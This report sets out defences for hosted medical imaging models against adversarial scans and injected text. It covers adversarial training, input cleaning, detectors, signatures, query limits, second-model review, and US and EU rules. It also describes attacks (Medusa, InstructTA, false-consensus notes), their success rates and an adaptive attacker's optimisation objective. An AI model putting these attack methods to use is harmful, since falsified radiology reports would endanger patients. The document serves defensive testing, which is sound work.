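In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of ten main risks. It broadens the entry on prompt leakage into "hidden context exposure", which also covers material such as descriptions of the tools a model can use. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, summarises the advice that developers should assume outsiders could discover this material, keep passwords out of it and never make it the only control on what users may do.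 *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, an account of the entry by the security training company SecureFlag, covers attackers who infer or reconstruct the hidden text as well as those who extract it, so it would include an attacker who guesses a prompt from the clinical use.

OWASP's advice on prompts is mainly about leaked credentials and bypassed permissions, not altered images, but it suggests that imaging providers should judge a service's safety as if the attacker had the prompt. They can still keep the prompt private for commercial reasons.

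### Making the encoder harder to fool

In adversarial training, developers train a model on altered images so that it learns to resist them. A provider can apply this to the image encoder alone:

minimise the average, over scans x, of the largest ‖ f_new(x′) − f_old(x) ‖² for any x′ within ε of x

Here f_old is the original encoder and f_new is the retrained one. For each scan, the training program searches for the altered version x′ that moves the features furthest from their original values. It then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that movement. The formula contains no prompt, so the protection does not depend on keeping the prompt secret.

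Wang and colleagues propose adversarial training that also includes prompts, either when developers first train the model or its encoder, or during fine-tuning. They did not test this, so its effect on InstructTA's success rate is unmeasured.

If the search for an adversarial change takes ten steps per scan, adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much compute as ordinary training. It also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and the protection may fail when an attacker changes pixels by more than the limit used in training. In a lung window 1,500 Hounsfield units wide, a limit of 4/255 per pixel is about 24 units. An encoder that learns to ignore changes of that size might also become less sensitive to faint nodules, so the provider should measure detection of faint findings before and after training.

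If a provider replaces a public encoder or fine-tunes it on private scans, the attacker no longer has an exact copy. Results from Shang and colleagues suggest that this helps most against small image changes. In their pneumonia tests with LLaVA-Med, most of the surrogate models shared the image encoder design of the PMC-CLIP retriever, and none shared that of MONET. With changes limited to 2/255, Medusa succeeded on 98% of X-rays with PMC-CLIP but only 14% with MONET. At 32/255, the rates were 99% and 87%. The retrievers also had different training data, so encoder design may not explain the whole gap.

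Avoiding popular general-purpose encoders would not have been enough to stop the attack. When Shang and colleagues removed the general CLIP model from their surrogates, the attack's success rate fell by only one to seven percentage points across six systems.

Replacing the encoder also requires retesting the whole product. If the FDA has cleared the device, the provider may need a new submission unless an agreed change control plan covers the replacement.

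### Cleaning the image first

Input transformation changes every incoming image in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern. Shang and colleagues tested Medusa against four versions:

- Random resizing and padding changes the image's size and position by an amount the attacker can't predict.
- Bit-depth reduction uses fewer grey levels, which can erase very small changes.
- ComDefend uses a neural network to compress the image and rebuild it without the fine noise.
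- DiffPure adds noise, then uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to remove it along with the attacker's changes.

The table shows how often Medusa still produced a false pneumonia report.

| Defence | LLaVA-Med | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52% | 51% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 55% | 51% |
| ComDefend | 57% | 44% |
| DiffPure | 43% | 39% |

Shang and colleagues conclude that Medusa remains effective against all four defences. That is fair, but the defences did help. How much is unclear, because Shang and colleagues do not state which retriever or perturbation budget these results are for. At a budget of 8/255, Medusa's success rate on this task without a defence ranged from 57% to 98%, depending on the system.

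The results for two older attacks in the same tests suggest which retriever was used. With the defences in place, these attacks succeeded 17% to 31% of the time on LLaVA-Med. Without defences, at 8/255, they had succeeded 93% to 96% of the time with PMC-CLIP, 27% to 31% with BiomedCLIP and 2% with MONET. BiomedCLIP fits the defended results best. DiffPure prevented about a third of Medusa's successes if the retriever was BiomedCLIP, and more than half if it was PMC-CLIP.

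There are no results for unaltered X-rays after cleaning, so some false pneumonia reports may have come from the defence, and its effect on ordinary accuracy is unknown. Reducing a real scan from 8 bits to 4 leaves 16 grey levels. In a soft-tissue window 400 Hounsfield units wide, each level covers 25 units, and two tissues that differ by less than that could look identical. A diffusion model could also smooth away a small nodule or create something that resembles one. A provider that adds a cleaning step has to validate it as part of the medical device.

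### Detecting an altered scan

Wang and colleagues also propose a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the features of clean and altered images. They did not test this either. A hosted service usually receives only one version of a scan, so it would need something to compare that version with.

A provider can run the model on both the received scan and a transformed copy, and treat a large change in the answer as a warning. "Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks", which introduced bit-depth reduction as a defense, used it in this way. The check roughly doubles the processing, and some ordinary scans will also give two different answers. An attacker who knows about the check can try to make both versions produce the same wrong report.

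Written instructions in an image need a different kind of detector. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested existing defences on medical AI systems that work from written records in *The Model Knows Better*. In one system, the best defence against each attack stopped both kinds of inserted instruction. But a note claiming that experts agreed on a particular answer still changed 31% of correct answers with one language model and 44% with another. The tests did not include images, but text added to a scan could also look like an ordinary annotation, and a filter that looks for commands would probably miss it.

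### Checking where the scan came from

A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a scan since a trusted computer signed it. The scanner, or a computer next to it, calculates a short code called a hash from the image data and signs it with a private key. The hosted service recalculates the hash and uses the matching public key to check the signature. Changing one pixel by one grey level gives a different hash, so the check detects perturbations of any size, whatever prompt or encoder the service uses.

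Digital signatures protect scans on the network, in the archive and at the gateway, as long as the attacker can't use the signing key. They don't stop someone who alters a scan before it is signed, or a patient or dishonest care provider who is authorized to submit images. None of the attack studies tested signatures in a hospital. The mathematics is well established, but managing keys and replacing or adapting older scanners is difficult in practice.

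Normal processing can also break a signature. In the chest CT example, the gateway changes the file when it removes the patient's name. The hospital can sign the pixels separately from the personal details, because the DICOM format supports signatures on selected parts of a file. Alternatively, it can let the gateway verify the original signature and then sign its own output.

A hospital that doesn't use digital signatures can still store a hash of each scan's pixels when the scan arrives from the scanner. If a result looks suspicious, staff can compare that hash with a hash of the scan the service received. This can show whether someone altered the image on the way, but it will not prevent the first wrong report.

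### Limiting queries

Query limits make it harder to refine an attack by trial and error, extract the prompt or test which encoder the model uses. SecureFlag recommends limits and logging to slow attempts to discover hidden context. Limits are inexpensive, but a busy hospital may legitimately send hundreds of scans a day, so a limit that suits its workload may still allow the 700 queries used to identify LLaVA's encoder.

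Query limits do little against transfer attacks such as InstructTA. A provider will probably learn more by checking its logs for unusual content, such as coloured grids, random noise or many near-identical copies of one scan. It can also keep test accounts separate from clinical ones and withhold confidence scores that customers don't need.

### A second model or a clinician

A second model can catch an error if the altered scan does not fool it too. The chance that both fail is:

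P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

Suppose altered scans fool one model 40% of the time. If a second model fails independently 10% of the time, both fail on 4% of the scans. If the second model instead shares the first one's encoder and fails in 80% of the cases where the first does, both fail on 32%. These figures are invented, but they show why the second model needs a different encoder.

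Sakib and colleagues found this problem in systems where several language models discuss a case. With the Qwen model, inserted text changed 28.7% of a single model's correct answers to the attacker's choice, compared with 26.8% in one group system and 21.7% in another. With Llama, the rate rose from 52.2% for the single model to 60.9% for the group. Every model in the group read the same altered record, so most could make the same mistake.

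Sakib and colleagues' own defence worked better. It separates the patient's findings from clinical judgments, then checks each judgment against the findings alone. On a set of medical exam questions, it cut the attack's success rate from 22–61% to 4–7%. This defence is harder to apply to an altered scan because the findings themselves may be false. The check would need evidence from elsewhere, such as earlier scans or laboratory results.

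For the chest CT service, a detector that takes no prompt might be a useful second model. Ordinary software could compare its list of nodules with the drafted report and send any disagreement to a radiologist. This is close to OWASP's advice to have an independent system inspect a model's output. Radiologists would have more to review, because the models would also disagree on some ordinary scans. If two models each get a yes-or-no answer wrong on 10% of ordinary scans, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of them.

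Clinician review protects best when the radiologist judges the scan before seeing the software's answer. The provider could hide the draft until the radiologist records an initial opinion, although the hospital would lose some of the time saving it paid for. For triage, the hospital could set a maximum waiting time for every scan, so that a missed alert can't leave an urgent case at the bottom of the queue indefinitely.

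None of this helps when an attacker has replaced the scan with a fake that also fools the radiologist. Signatures are more useful in that case, so a hospital needs both kinds of protection.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Shang and colleagues do not describe adapting Medusa to the four transformations, so these defences might work less well against an attacker who has prepared for them than the results suggest.

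Random resizing is a good example. An image made for one size and position may stop working when the service changes them. But an attacker who knows about the resizing can simulate many possible versions and make an image that works on average:

maximise the average, over random choices r, of S( F( Tᵣ(x′), p ), yₜ ) while no pixel changes by more than ε

Tᵣ is the transformation with random choice r, and S again measures how close the answer is to the attacker's target yₜ. The attacker does not need to predict which choice the service will make. They can also include other transformations in the calculation, or use a surrogate that behaves like those transformations.

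Sakib and colleagues report that their defence remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked and against attackers who rewrote their text after seeing the system's answer. A provider should test an imaging defence against both kinds of attacker. A defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it could fail if information about it leaks.

Two checks can expose a weak test. The attack's success rate should generally rise with its budget, and an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one using a surrogate. If either check fails, the test attack is probably faulty, and a low success rate is weak evidence that the defence works.

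### A test plan for a provider

A provider can add the controls missing from the InstructTA study. For the chest CT service, it could run the following test on an isolated copy, using scans with patient details removed:

1. Record the exact versions of the prompt, model, preprocessing and rules for reporting findings.
2. Select scans with and without nodules, then choose the wrong answer for each. Hiding a nodule and adding one should have separate results.
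3. Ask someone who has seen only the public documents to write the guessed prompts. An employee who knows the real prompt could unconsciously copy it.
4. Make an altered version of every scan under each of the eight conditions in the table below, with the same budget and number of steps.
5. Send these scans through the whole service with its true prompt. Include unaltered scans and scans with random noise of the same size as controls.
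6. Ask radiologists to score the reports without telling them which condition produced each one. They should record both the chosen error and any other clinically important error.

"Unknown encoder" means no part of the attack uses the service's own encoder, including the part that matches the image to text. The surrogate must also have a component that takes the prompt as input, because otherwise all four prompt conditions will produce the same images.

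The success rates in this table are invented.

| Prompt used to make the image | Known encoder | Unknown encoder |
|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 48% | 14% |
| Guessed from the deployment domain | 45% | 12% |
| From the wrong domain, such as road traffic | 33% | 9% |
| No prompt | 37% | 10% |

When the attacker knows the encoder, hiding the exact prompt lowers the attack's success by only 3 percentage points. Knowing the right domain instead of using a wrong one adds 12 points, and guessing a prompt instead of using none adds 8. Hiding the encoder lowers the success of guessed prompts by 33 points. A provider with these results would gain little by guarding the prompt more closely and should focus on the encoder and the origin of its scans.

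The provider needs enough scans to tell such differences from chance. With 400 scans, a success rate of 45% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Using the same scans in every condition makes the comparisons more precise. Even if none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

Two extra test runs would be useful. One uses adversarial images made on the public version of any encoder that the provider has fine-tuned. The other attacks the complete model with the true prompt to estimate the worst case, such as an insider attack.

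Next, the provider can add one defence at a time and repeat the test against an attacker who knows about that defence. The provider should also measure accuracy on unaltered scans each time, because a defence that blocks a few rare attacks but causes the model to miss more real nodules could leave patients worse off. The provider should test again after changing the prompt, model or preprocessing, though a smaller test may be enough.

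### The rules in the United States and the European Union

The main rules differ in whether they are binding and whether they mention altered inputs.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Treatment of adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US law on device cybersecurity, Section 524B | In force | Not named |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final but not binding | Covers device security in general |
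| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft | Names evasion as a risk |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Not named |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Named |

Section 524B, which Congress enacted in December 2022, sets cybersecurity requirements for "cyber devices" (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). These devices contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A hosted imaging product that needs FDA authorisation would normally qualify.

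A company applying for FDA authorisation of a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a process for disclosing them. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates and list the device's software components. A provider could reasonably treat a practical adversarial attack as a vulnerability under these duties, but the law does not require a particular test or set a maximum success rate for attacks. The duties cover applications submitted since late March 2023, so an older device may not have gone through this review. Before the law, the FDA dealt with device cybersecurity through its quality rules and guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

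FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives the agency's current recommendations on device design, labelling and the documents companies should submit. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the update added no new technical requirements and mainly aligned the guidance with new quality management rules. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to review the guidance even though it is not binding. A company can use another approach, but it still has to satisfy the statute.

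The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists evasion as one of seven examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect, according to Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers. The draft is open to comment and creates no current requirement. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of lower-priority guidance.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists adversarial training, input verification, anomaly detection and performance monitoring among the measures the FDA recommends. It also says submissions should include threat models that consider AI-specific attacks. A provider could use results from the eight-condition test as evidence for such a threat model. The article gives hashes on training data as an example of an integrity check, but these would not detect changes to a patient's scan, so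 the provider would need a separate check on incoming images.

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. They must also set minimum IT security requirements, including protection against unauthorised access. The regulation does not name adversarial examples, but a manufacturer that knows they could harm patients would struggle to justify leaving them out of the risk assessment.

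Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Imaging AI is generally high-risk under the Act if the medical device rules require an independent body to assess it.

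The 2026 Digital Omnibus delayed these duties. It came into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported that month, and moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. A product already on the market by then will normally come under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply directly. Providers should check the outcome before relying on the 2028 date.

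Providers will have to justify what is "appropriate" for each use, because Article 15 does not set a perturbation budget, an acceptable success rate or a required defence. A service that makes decisions without a clinician needs stronger evidence than one that offers a second reading, even if both use the same model.
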